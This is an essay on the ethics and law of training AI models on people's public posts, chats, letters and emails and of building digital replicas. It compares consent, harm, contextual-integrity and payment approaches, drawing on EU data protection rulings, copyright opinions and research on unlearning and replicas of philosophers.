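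The US philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, a way to judge a reuse of information that doesn't depend on harm or individual consent. She argues that every social setting has norms about who may pass what kind of information about whom, to whom and on what terms, and that what matters is whether a flow of information fits those norms. For example, a patient tells her doctor how much she drinks. The doctor may tell a specialist, even though the patient signed nothing, but he may not tell her employer, even if the employer wouldn't act on it.

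Orrù compares three approaches to public data. Ploug's consent approach would forbid AI profiling unless people agree to it. The information approach, from the German legal scholar Marion Albers, distinguishes data, which are recorded signs, from information, which is the meaning somebody draws from them in a particular situation. A man who writes that a friend let him down has shared the sentence and the disappointment, but not a diagnosis of paranoia, even if a program can produce one from his posts. The context approach is Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. The three approaches lead to different conclusions about the writer's blog.

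| Approach | What makes a reuse wrong | Pretraining on the writer's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She didn't agree to it | Wrong, because nobody asked her |
| Information | Somebody draws out facts about her that she didn't mean to share | Mostly acceptable, because the developer wants to learn English and general knowledge, not facts about her |
| Context | Her words move into a setting with different norms | Suspect, because a chatbot's users aren't her readers |

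In Orrù's view, the information approach, unlike the consent approach, doesn't rely on individuals to police companies, but it has to be applied case by case and protects people poorly against uses nobody has thought of yet. The context approach treats the movement of information from one setting to another as a general warning sign.

Some critics of the context approach object that it derives what people ought to do from what they already do. Others say that it resists good changes along with bad ones, or that it assumes people agree about the norms when they don't. Orrù takes these objections seriously and proposes combining the context approach with the information approach. If the setting changed, the company would have to show that the new use fits the norms of the old setting, and legislators could change those norms when they no longer protect people.

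Pretraining always raises the warning sign, since every blog post that enters a training set changes setting, so the company has to justify the reuse. It could point to search engines, which also copy nearly every public page without asking, and few bloggers mind. But search engines follow a rule that most site owners understand, in which sites let programs copy their pages and receive visitors in return. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) treats it as a standard point that the web rested on this bargain. A chatbot that answers a question from what it learned in training usually sends the blogger no visitors. On this view, training on her posts is easier to defend if the company gives something back, and harder if its product replaces visits to her site.

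Contextual integrity is also useful for judging what a model produces. According to Orrù, Hannah Brown and colleagues argue that developers can't protect privacy just by deleting private information from the training data, because whether information is private depends on where it appears. For example, a plumber's phone number is public on his website but private in a leaked message to his therapist. Brown and colleagues would call a model privacy-preserving only if a person's data could never appear outside the setting where she expected it. A developer that trains on the whole web can't promise that, but it can train its model to refuse when a stranger asks where a private person lives.

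If norms matter, people's opinions matter too. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed AI practitioners in academia and industry, as well as members of the public. They advertised through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people answer each other's surveys. Of the 336 people who replied, they kept 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans.

One question was whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% said no and 4% (about 8 people) said yes, compared with 64% and 31% (about 24 people) among practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to get permission, and that their careers benefit from quicker research.

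The volunteers weren't a random sample, and people who are angry about AI may be more willing to answer, so a random sample might well give a figure below 90%. The question also left out compromises such as an opt-out, a payment or a limit to non-commercial models. Still, it seems unlikely that most people regard training as a normal use of a public post, since most of the people in this sample who build the systems don't.

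### The legitimate-interests test

EU data protection law doesn't let companies use personal data freely just because the data are public. They need one of the law's six grounds, and AI developers often rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how this ground applies to AI models. A company has to pass three tests:

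1. It has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose, so that no less intrusive method would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh its own.

For the third test, the Board looks partly at what people could reasonably expect, including whether they made the data public, what relationship they have with the company, and whether they even know the data are online. A company can shift the balance in its favor by reducing the effect on people, for example by leaving out sites that object, letting people opt out without giving reasons, and giving them time to do so before training on their data. The Board also refused to assume that a trained model is anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's personal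 data out of it is insignificant.

The three tests mostly follow the harm-based justification, since they weigh a benefit against its effect on people. The question about expectations is close to contextual integrity. The opt-out gives each person a veto, much as the English rule on medical records does, but no one has to consent before their data is used.

Meta planned to train AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram from the end of May 2025, and let users object through an online form. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, but the court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and couldn't have achieved its aim as well by less intrusive means. It also gave weight to the fact that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta said it would remove direct identifiers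 such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. Because the case was urgent, the court made only a summary assessment.

The court's reasoning about harm is sound, but Meta had a weaker case for not asking permission than a company that copies anonymous pages, because it knew how to reach its users and did notify them. It could have included a "yes" button in the same message. Presumably it didn't because few people would have pressed it, but getting less data doesn't make asking impossible. The objection form also protects only the person who fills it in. If a woman objects and her brother posts a public photo of her with a caption about her illness, her objection won't keep his post out of the training data.

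Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that EU governments agreed in October to support a new article explicitly allowing companies to process personal data on the ground of legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. Many companies already do so, but the practice has been legally disputed. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus and isn't law yet. In October the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027.

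Campaigners call the plan a blanket permission, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), and *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls it "digital expropriation". The June 2026 draft by the Council of the EU was less sweeping than these phrases suggest, since companies would still have to weigh people's interests. The draft also lists safeguards to consider, including an unconditional right to object, respect for technical signals that forbid AI training, and measures against models repeating their training data. An unconditional right would improve people's position, because under present law they normally have to give reasons that concern their own situation when they object. How much these safeguards would protect people depends largely on whether the final text requires them or merely recommends considering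 them, and the October text may differ from the June draft.

"Expropriation" also implies that people own their personal data, and ownership is the weakest argument for letting them control it. The better criticism is that governments would settle in advance a question the Board wanted regulators to ask case by case. A company that trains a translation model on public posts would start from the same presumption as one that trains a model to guess people's debts.

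### The copyright exception

Copyright law raises a separate question, since a developer has to copy text to train on it. An EU directive of 2019 lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which means automated analysis to find information such as patterns and trends. The European Copyright Society (2025) explains that this exception has two versions, one for scientific research and one for any purpose, including commercial ones. Copyright holders can opt out of the second. The directive came before ChatGPT and similar tools, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers training them.

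In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his view in the court's first case about generative AI. A Hungarian company, Like Company, had sued Google because the chatbot Gemini summarised articles from its websites. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles and because training isn't the kind of "online use" that the press publishers' right covers. He added that the text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) summarises this as permission to train on news unless publishers opt out.

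The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) doesn't bind the judges, who will rule later, and in its introduction Szpunar calls some of his remarks on the hypothetical questions provisional. He finds that training involves copying, which the exception permits. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training as such isn't copying, because the model encodes statistical patterns. On either view, the writer can't stop a developer that lawfully collected her posts from training on them, unless she opted out.

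It isn't clear how she would do that. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Hungarian court also asked what counts as an appropriate way to opt out. If the judges follow Szpunar and don't answer the questions about training, they probably won't answer that one either. The usual method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages on a website that automated programs should leave alone. Only the site's owner can edit it, so the writer can use it on her own blog but not on the shopping site where she posts reviews or the newspaper site that publishes her columns.

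Opting out can also harm a publisher. Schrepel cites the opinion's statement that Google uses the same programs to collect pages for its search engine and its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may drop out of search results. Since 2023, Google has offered a separate signal for refusing to have pages used to train Gemini, which reduces the problem for training. The problem is still serious for sites that want to appear in search results but not have their pages used in a chatbot's answers. If a publisher does not object because it would lose most of its readers, its silence is poor evidence of agreement. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly agreed to the chatbot's use of them.

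### Objecting after training

An opt-out works best before a developer collects the data. If a writer blocks automated programs this year, developers may still find her older posts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many of them use. A developer that respects her objection can find and delete her posts from its collection before training the next model, but this doesn't change the current one.

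The only certain way to remove her influence from a finished model is to retrain it without her posts. For a large model that could cost many millions of dollars, and no company would do it for one blogger. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain texts. A simple method runs training in reverse on those texts, adjusting the parameters to make the right next word less likely instead of more likely. The developer also trains the model on other material so that it doesn't get worse at everything else.

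Unlearning works partially. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most reduced word-for-word copying, but only one avoided leaving strong traces that the texts had been in the training data, and the methods generally made the models less useful. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that rounding a model's parameters to fewer digits, which companies often do to make it cheaper to run, can undo much of the effect. Models that had kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget had 83% of it after rounding. Unlearning had changed each parameter only slightly, so rounding often erased the change. Newer methods may do better, but an author who asks for removal should get evidence that the text is gone, and unlearning can't yet reliably provide it.

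Companies mostly stop the model from giving out the text, for example with a filter that blocks a particular name or address. Under the June draft, a company that accidentally collected sensitive data, such as health details, would have to remove it when it found it. If removal meant rebuilding the model, the company could instead keep the data from influencing answers or reaching anyone else. A filter would protect the woman in hiding nearly as well as deletion, as long as the company runs the model itself. If the company has published the parameters, other people can run the model without the filter.

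A filter achieves much less for somebody who objects on principle, because her writing still helps build the product against her wishes. A veto that takes effect only with the next model respects her authority over future uses, which is also all that UK Biobank offers participants who withdraw. Such a veto is fair if the company announces its plans early enough for people to object before training begins.

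### Paying without asking

Even if asking permission is impractical and the harm to each author is negligible, authors may think it unfair that a company makes billions from their work and pays them nothing. A third possible answer, based on fairness, is to let developers train without asking but require them to pay. This would apply even to an author who lost nothing, because she would be claiming a share of the gain. It also avoids the question of whether training is theft.

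The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, the management scholar Thomas Malone and a colleague have proposed a "learnright", a new right alongside copyright that would require developers to license the works they use to train AI. A right to license normally includes a right to refuse, which would make the learnright a consent rule. A weaker version would require payment but not permission. Many European countries treat private copying this way. People there may copy music for themselves, and a levy on blank discs or devices goes to the artists.

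European law already has room to separate permission from payment. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Press release No 168/26* (2026) summarises another of Szpunar's opinions, on a Belgian law about online platforms and streaming. Under that law, authors and performers who have signed away their right to authorise a use keep a right to be paid for it, and collecting societies claim the payment for them. Szpunar thinks EU law allows this in principle, provided that right holders can also permit the use for free, though he objects to some of the Belgian law's details. Schrepel reports that, in his opinion on Gemini, Szpunar also recognises that individual licences would be expensive to negotiate and that a fixed tariff may work better in such cases. The European Copyright Society wants the European Commission to examine rights to payment for authors.

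The sums would be small for most people. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year into a fund and divided it by each author's share of 15 trillion training tokens, the writer would get $8.67 a year. If she were losing $2,000 a year in commissions, the fund would need about $231 billion a year to make up for it at the same rate. Sharing by volume would also reward whoever published the most text, including people who fill websites with junk. A fund for the professions that lose the most work would do more good, but it would compensate people for harm, so the money would no longer be divided according to the fairness argument for paying every author.

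Paying everyone is also hard to organise. Collecting societies keep track of novelists and composers, but not of someone who answered plumbing questions on a forum for fifteen years. If nobody claims that person's share, the money might go to large publishers, which keep good records. Some of these publishers own the copyright in work by writers who would receive none of the money.

Opponents of payment say that human writers also learn from what they read and owe its authors nothing. That is largely true, but people usually buy the books or borrow them from libraries that bought them, and one reader can't then answer millions of customers at once. Opponents could also argue that the public already gets its share of the benefits through free chatbots. This argument is better, at least for authors who use them, and stronger still if the developer publishes its model for anyone to use.

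Payment can satisfy an author who wants a share of the money, but it does much less for one who wants a say in how the work is used. You would probably still object if the stranger who napped in your bed had left $50 on the pillow, whereas a farmer might happily accept $50 from someone who camped in his field. Most public posts are more like the field, so a fair payment could resolve much of the complaint about pretraining. It would not help the woman whose old address the model gives out, because she needs the company to stop the disclosure.

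## Fine-tuning on personal writing

The writer's 100,000 words were about one part in 115 million of the pretraining data. But if somebody fine-tunes an existing model on those words alone, the model picks up the writer's vocabulary, opinions and jokes.

Harm is easier to trace when a model is fine-tuned on one person's writing. If a product is built from ten columnists' archives and any nine would have been enough, none of the ten can show that the use of her own archive cost her anything. But nobody can fine-tune a model on one writer without using her writing. If the model costs her $2,000 a year in commissions, then under the counterfactual test the whole $2,000 is harm done by using her posts.

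The model can also memorise far more of what she wrote. Her posts take up roughly 600 kilobytes. At the rate Morris and colleagues estimated, a model with seven billion parameters could memorise about 3 gigabytes, some 5,000 times as much. Pretraining has probably used most of that capacity already, but fine-tuning can overwrite part of it. A model trained on the same posts dozens of times will probably reproduce long passages word for word, which matters much more if the training data includes her diary.

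The usual justifications for not asking for consent are weak when a developer fine-tunes a model on one columnist's writing. The developer knows who she is and can email her. Her refusal can't cause consent bias, because the data isn't meant to represent a wider group. The benefits are usually modest, since the model mainly helps people who want columns like hers, and the duty of easy rescue hardly requires her to supply them.

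Being able to ask someone for permission doesn't mean you have to. Suppose a newspaper fine-tunes a model on a finance minister's speeches to show voters how he would probably answer questions he refuses to take, and labels every answer as an imitation. It could easily ask him, and he would say no. Requiring his permission would let politicians veto criticism based on what they said in public. Or suppose a researcher fine-tunes models on 50 public blogs to find out how easily software can unmask anonymous writers, publishes only averages and deletes the models. Asking the bloggers would be polite, but they lose nothing if she doesn't, and no model writes in their names. The case for asking is much stronger when the text is a diary or a letter, which people have an obvious right to keep private, or when the model will write in a private person's name.

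### Chats, emails and notes

Unlike someone who models a single writer, a company that trains on its users' chats mixes text from a great many people. Each person's share is tiny, as it is in training on the open web, and the model doesn't write like any of them. But unlike people who post on the open web, the users never published their text, so a memorised sentence could reveal something new. The company can also ask them for consent, because they log in.

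The large AI services ask for consent, but only in a limited sense. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its consumer terms. It had not previously trained on consumers' chats by default. Under the new terms, people on its free and personal paid plans had to choose whether to allow training on their new or resumed chats, and existing users had to decide by 8 October to keep using Claude. The switch on the notice was already set to allow training. Anthropic keeps the chats of people who leave it on for up to five years, instead of 30 days.

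As of late 2025, OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations from personal accounts unless the user turned off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Google also used adults' conversations with its chatbot Gemini to improve its models unless they turned off the setting that saved their activity.

Anthropic's notice was better than a setting deep in a menu, because users had to respond to it. But someone who clicks "Accept" to get back to work may not notice the switch, and EU law doesn't treat a box ticked in advance as consent. All three companies left business customers' chats out of training by default, presumably because firms have lawyers who would insist on it. If companies can exclude the data of customers who negotiate, they can hardly say that it's impossible to ask everyone else first. Their better argument is that training on each chat does little harm and improves the product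 for everybody, which is a harm-based justification with an opt-out.

Emails are a harder case because they have a sender and a recipient, and only one of them may use the service that wants to train on them. Google said in November 2025 that it didn't train Gemini on the content of Gmail. A chat can raise the same problem. If a man pastes in his sister's message and asks how to reply, her settings don't protect her in his account.

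Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026) argue in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* that training AI on therapy conversations should require separate consent. Ordinary therapists occasionally record a session to train or evaluate other therapists, usually less than once a year per patient. They need a special consent form, and the patient can withdraw. Online therapy companies often record every session and rely on terms that few people read. Larrauri and colleagues cite a STAT News report that Lyra Health, which provides therapy through employers, used transcripts without names to develop a chatbot. People who depend on this kind of employer-provided service must accept the terms or go without care.

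Under their proposal, a company would have to ask for permission to train separately from permission to treat, and explain in plain language which data it will use, what it will infer from them, what it is building and who will pay whom. They also want patients on the boards that govern such systems. They don't think removing names is enough, because combining datasets can reveal who somebody is, and because employers or insurers could use profiles drawn from the data to avoid people with costly conditions. Removing names also protects patients less in a transcript than in a table of blood tests, since a patient may spend an hour describing a feud in a small town, which could identify them.

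Companies often reply that asking for this kind of consent is infeasible and would slow innovation. It is hard to believe that asking is infeasible when a company's patients are already typing into its app. The concern about innovation has some merit because of consent bias, which arises when the people who agree differ from those who don't. Suppose 2,000 of a service's 100,000 patients have had a psychotic episode. If 30% of the other patients agree to training but only 5% of the 2,000 do, patients who have had an episode fall from 2% of the people in the data to about 0.3%, and the chatbot may respond badly to the people it could hurt most. But instead of taking everybody's transcripts, the company could pay such patients to take part in a proper study or ask clinicians to write realistic conversations.

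Separate consent also means little if people are worse off for refusing. Larrauri and colleagues' rule would therefore work only if patients got the same therapist at the same price whether or not they agreed, and if the employer never learned what they chose.

### A model of one philosopher

A digital replica is a model built to answer or write as a particular person. The most carefully tested one imitated Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who spent much of his career on consciousness and whether machines could have minds. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) describe the early versions in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*. Dennett gave them a folder of his work. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, then fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 13 books and 185 articles, nearly two million words, in four passes. The better answers were nearly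 as good as a first-year student's account of Dennett's views.

They then fine-tuned a larger version of GPT-3 on more of Dennett's work and asked it four times what he would say about whether AI could have "phenomenal consciousness". Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None made the point Dennett would have made, that the phrase itself is misleading.

In the main experiment of *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions, Dennett once each and the model four times each. Participants saw the five answers to a question and tried to pick out Dennett's. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The team expected experts on Dennett's work to be right about 80% of the time, but the 25 who took part scored 51%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, and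 ordinary participants did little better than chance.

GPT-3 dates from 2020. Readers would probably find it harder now to tell a model's answers from Dennett's, because expert readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' 2025 study thought fine-tuned models caught an author's style better than trained writers did. That study didn't test whether a model gets an author's opinions right. A model that misstates Dennett's views is worse for him if it sounds exactly like him, because readers have less reason to doubt it.

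The Dennett team asked for Dennett's permission before building anything, Strasser told Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. She said that choosing a living philosopher over Kant meant they could ask him what he thought of the answers. They also agreed to share sample answers only with his explicit permission. Schwitzgebel and colleagues advise others to get an author's permission before fine-tuning a model on that author's work.

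In *AUTOGEN*, Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the published papers of three members of their team, making one model for each and a fourth from the work of all three. The fine-tuned models' outputs varied more in quality than the ordinary GPT-3's, but many were better in style, format, overall quality and new ideas. The three could easily consent to the use of their own writing, but academic papers often have several authors, so a model of one scholar may also learn from colleagues' sentences. If one of the three withdrew consent for the fourth model, the other two would have to train a new one.

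### Consent that can expire

Pistilli and Trevelin see three problems with relying on consent for generative AI. The scope problem is that nobody can foresee what a model will produce, so nobody can give properly informed consent. They describe a voice actor whose audiobook recordings could be used to produce hate speech. The temporality problem is that a person consents once, while the model and its output can last and spread indefinitely. Later developers may train on that output, and its connection to the original permission weakens each time, which Pistilli and Trevelin call "consent decay". The autonomy trap is that a person who freely agrees may help build something that later limits her, such as a system that scores her for loans or a synthetic version of her that says things she rejects.

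They ask whether a more dynamic form of consent could help and leave the question open. Under one version, the person would approve what the model writes before anyone publishes it, as Dennett did, and her permission for the model itself would expire after, say, a year unless she renewed it.

Having the writer approve each output answers the scope problem well when there are few outputs. If the model drafts 20 columns a month, she can read them all and judge actual sentences instead of guessing what a model might say. This can be impractical for a replica that talks to people. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) gives the example of LuFlot, a chatbot based on the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi that students can converse with. If such a chatbot answered 500 questions a day, the person it was based on would need more than eight hours to review the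 answers at a minute each. That person could only approve topics, audiences and a sample of the answers. This is broad consent, and it needs the same limits and outside checks as the broad consent given to a biobank.

Permission that expires deals with part of the temporality problem, because a replica is much easier to delete than a blog's influence on a pretrained model. Many developers fine-tune by leaving the original parameters unchanged and storing the changes in a small separate file. Deleting that file and any copies removes the replica without affecting the original model. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a method called SISA that works on a similar principle. It splits training data into separate parts, so that removing one person's data means retraining only on the part that held it. With a replica, that part holds only one person's data. But deletion doesn't remove published columns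 or leaked copies of the file, and other companies may already have trained on the columns. To guard against leaks, the writer would have to insist that one organisation keep the model on its own computers.

The autonomy trap, in which a free choice limits later ones, is harder to judge. Publishing a memoir or signing a lease also limits later choices, and people don't usually think that makes the choice invalid. A replica of a writer is worse than a memoir in one respect, because a memoir stays as she wrote it while the replica goes on producing opinions, possibly including ones she has abandoned. If she spent years defending private schools and then changed her mind, a model trained on her archive would probably keep defending them in her voice. An annual renewal would let her stop it, as long as she could afford to. If the replica had replaced her own columns and she needed the income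 from it for rent, she might renew it reluctantly every year. A contract could give her a minimum period of notice and pay after she ends it, but it could not bring back readers who had got used to the replica.

Pistilli and Trevelin mention another approach, which Catherine Flick developed from work by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill. It treats consent as waiving particular expectations that others must otherwise respect, rather than as an exercise of autonomy. Most of the writer's protection then comes from firm norms, such as a rule that nobody may use a replica to talk to her bank or deceive her family. She waives only specific protections, for instance by letting one newspaper publish labeled columns by the replica. This seems better suited to replicas than asking her to imagine everything a model might do, although somebody still has to decide which protections she is allowed to waive.

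Other proposals give more weight to harm. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), the philosopher John Danaher introduces a principle that he and Sven Nyholm devised for deciding when such copies are permissible. They think the risks are significant and hard to reduce to an acceptable level. The expert consensus paper *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* proposes a framework based on harm and proportionality, with permission as a supporting value. For a living writer who can be asked, it seems that permission should come first, since even a harmless replica would wrong her if it were made against her wishes. But the framework also has to cover people who died recently or centuries ago, who can't give permission.

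### The dead and the people who wrote to them

Dennett died in April 2024. His permission for the model and the answers he approved still matters, but nobody can ask him about new answers. Strasser and colleagues had already noted that their arrangement wouldn't work for dead authors.

An author can decide in advance on some uses of a model trained on her writing. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She fine-tunes a model on all her work, writes a detailed outline of the ending and asks her spouse to run the model after her death. The model produces an ending she would have accepted. The paper concludes that she has, in a sense, finished the novel, if only in a second-best way. She agreed to let one person use the model to write a particular ending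 for one book, which is more specific than most consent people give to AI companies.

Suppose another author dies suddenly, leaving 400 letters and no instructions. Her children hold the copyright and license a company to build a chatbot that writes new letters in her manner. The license makes the copying legal, but she never consented. Whether she can be harmed is disputed. Iglesias and colleagues cite philosophers who think that events after a person's death can damage that person's interests, for example by ruining their reputation. On that view, a chatbot that makes her seem cruel harms her. If interests end at death, the harm-based justification protects only the living, such as a daughter who has to read the letters.

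Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, and Brod published them instead. Many readers are glad he did, so a great enough benefit can perhaps outweigh a dead person's wishes. But a model trained to imitate Kafka would produce text he never wrote, which would show readers far less about what he thought than the manuscripts do. A label saying that a machine wrote the text may be enough when imitating a poet who died in 1820, but perhaps not for someone who died last year, whose family and friends are still grieving and whose wishes are usually easier to establish. For private letters, a reasonable default would be to allow no replica for some decades after the author's death unless the author agreed to one, while letting scholars study the letters in other ways.

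Companies' interests are another reason for caution. In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, Zohny (2025) asks who controls digital versions of the dead as firms build services to preserve and sell them. If the firm that runs a replica of a dead mother raises its price or goes bankrupt, her children may pay whatever it asks or lose the replica and grieve for her again.

Training on letters also affects the author's correspondents. If friends wrote half of a 400-letter archive, her permission doesn't cover their half. Her own letters discuss them too, and she can't waive a friend's claim to keep an affair secret. Strasser and colleagues worried that their model would attribute to Dennett the views of philosophers he discussed. A model trained on both sides of a correspondence could similarly attribute a friend's confession to the author, or the reverse.

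Iglesias and colleagues imagine a replica that uses intimate messages only when it can verify that it is talking to the person's partner. Fine-tuning can't reliably enforce this, because everything the model learned is stored in the same parameters. Keeping the letters in a database outside the model, where it can look them up, works better because ordinary software can then check who is asking. A careful builder would train only on letters the author wrote, remove passages about living people, and ask permission from the correspondents who can still give it. For a famous author this could take months, but it is much less work than developers face with the open web, so the difficulty is not much of an excuse for skipping it.

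### An employee's emails

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, employers have proposed making digital copies of their employees. Suppose a sales manager leaves after twelve years, and her company fine-tunes a model on the 40,000 emails she sent so that it can answer her customers as she would. Those emails will mention a sick child, a quarrel with a colleague and perhaps a union meeting. The company probably owns the copyright in them, but that doesn't settle whether it may use these private details without her permission.

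An employee whose manager brings a consent form to her performance review has good reason to fear the consequences of refusing, so her signature is weak evidence of what she wants. For the same reason, European data protection regulators doubt that employees can usually give their employers valid consent. Consent is more reliable once she has another job, or if a union negotiates the terms for everyone.

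Harm is a more useful test here. By that test, the company's plan is hard to justify if the model replaces her while she still works there. It is much easier to justify if the company trains on the whole sales team's answers to customers, with everything personal removed, and has the model reply in the company's name. Customers then wouldn't think they were hearing from her, and the firm would keep her skill much as it would if she had trained her successor. In any case, the company should need her agreement to sign her name to messages she didn't write, and that agreement should end when her job ends.

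### A model that nobody else uses

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* that people train a model on their own writing to get advice on moral decisions. Each user would choose the texts, such as reflections, social media posts and records of past conversations, and the model could run on her own computer. It might help her notice that her choices don't match the values she claims. If she includes messages from friends, training on them is close to rereading them, and few friends would object.

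A private model of somebody else is more troubling. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* describes John, who has a private chatbot of his former partner, Abigail, and notes that she may have no legal recourse. Suppose he fine-tuned it on the messages she sent him, it never leaks, and she never finds out. On the harm-based view, it is hard to say what is wrong with this. The chatbot may even do some good if talking to it stops him from calling her.

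John's defenders can rightly add that he is free to reread Abigail's messages and imagine what she would say, and a rule against imagining people would be absurd. But she ended the relationship, and he has used her intimate words to make a version of her that can't leave. This is much closer to the stranger's nap than to a daydream, and it wrongs her for the same reason. Authorities could hardly detect such models without searching people's computers, so the law may have to rely on companies refusing to offer them without the other person's agreement.

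Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, describe the real case of Sun Kai, who talks every day to an AI avatar of his dead mother. His avatar and John's chatbot both simulate someone who can't object, but Sun Kai's mother never refused to keep talking to him, and many mothers would be glad to comfort their sons. Guessing that she would be glad isn't consent, though it gives him a reason John lacks. That reason would no longer hold if he sold the avatar's conversation or if she had told him she didn't want this.

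## Imitating an individual's style

Style imitation means producing new work in a recognisable person's manner without copying any one of their works. A replica of Dennett or of a dead mother stands in for that person, whereas someone who imitates a columnist usually just wants a new column that reads like one of hers, and may be happy to sign it himself. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, distinguish a piece's content, the objects and ideas in it, from its style, the way the maker expresses them. Columns about school fees and dogs have different content, but readers may recognise the same writer in both from her long first sentences and the jokes at her own expense.

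Someone can imitate a writer's style without copying her words, using her identity or cloning her voice. A rival who pastes one of her paragraphs into his article copies her words, whatever his own style is like. An advertiser who signs her name to a dull review uses her identity, even though nobody would think it sounded like her. A company that clones her speaking voice for a radio advert uses something closer to her body, though the script may be nothing like her prose.

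### Why copyright leaves style free

According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, copyright lets creators control who may copy, distribute and communicate their work. These rights apply to particular works, whereas a style is a pattern that runs through many. US courts ask whether a new text is "substantially similar" to protected parts of an existing one. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that most AI output will fall short of that standard.

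There are good reasons for copyright not to cover style. If Monet had owned impressionism, Renoir would have needed his permission to use it, and under today's rules Monet's heirs could have refused permission until 1996. A style would also be hard to define. Many columnists write long first sentences and laugh at themselves, and a court would have to decide how many such habits a columnist must combine to own the combination.

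*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* quotes the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel's view that style is a combination of expressive choices, which may deserve copyright protection together even if none of them does alone and they are spread over several works. On that view, a model that had learned from all of an author's books could infringe her copyright without repeating a sentence. Copyright law doesn't generally protect style this broadly.

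### The parity argument

V. S. Naipaul tried early in his career to write like P. G. Wodehouse, and nobody thinks he should have asked permission. According to the parity argument, AI developers don't need permission either, because a model also learns from published work and produces new work in a similar manner. Judge William Alsup made this comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books used to train Claude. He remarked that a person who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not break copyright law.

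Anyone who rejects the argument has to find a morally relevant difference between the human learner and the machine, one that doesn't also imply that people who imitate each other do wrong. Philosophers have been looking for such a difference since artists began to call AI images theft.

Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, asks what artists mean when they call AI art theft, since nobody has taken their paintings. Some mean plagiarism, including taking credit for a style that someone else developed. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt produced high-quality fantasy scenes, and its maker disabled this only after he objected publicly. Goetze doesn't think style theft can show that AI art as such is theft, because novices have always imitated artists they admire.

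Goetze appeals to theft of labour instead. One artist compared AI developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bakers do real work, but they have no right to the wheat. Goetze supports the comparison with John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people own their labour and therefore own what they make when they mix that labour with materials nobody owns. On this view, an artist who mixes her labour with shared materials such as stories and techniques owns the resulting picture, and a developer who takes it has no right to build a model with it.

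Goetze argues that artists who learn from another's pictures aren't thieves, because artists share their work under norms that allow other people to take inspiration from it. No such norm covers mass collection for AI, Goetze says, so developers needed explicit consent. Goetze adds that image generators work at a speed and scale that deprive artists of a living, including many who were already badly paid, while large companies take the gains. In Goetze's view, royalties wouldn't fix this, because artists would still lose the opportunity to work.

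These answers support different conclusions. If the wrong is the lack of consent, a company that trained only on pictures it had permission to use would do nothing wrong, yet its model could put just as many illustrators out of work. If the wrong is the unfair distribution of gains, it is serious, but "theft" is a poor name for it. The appeal to norms is also weaker than it looks, because no established norm covers a use while it is new.

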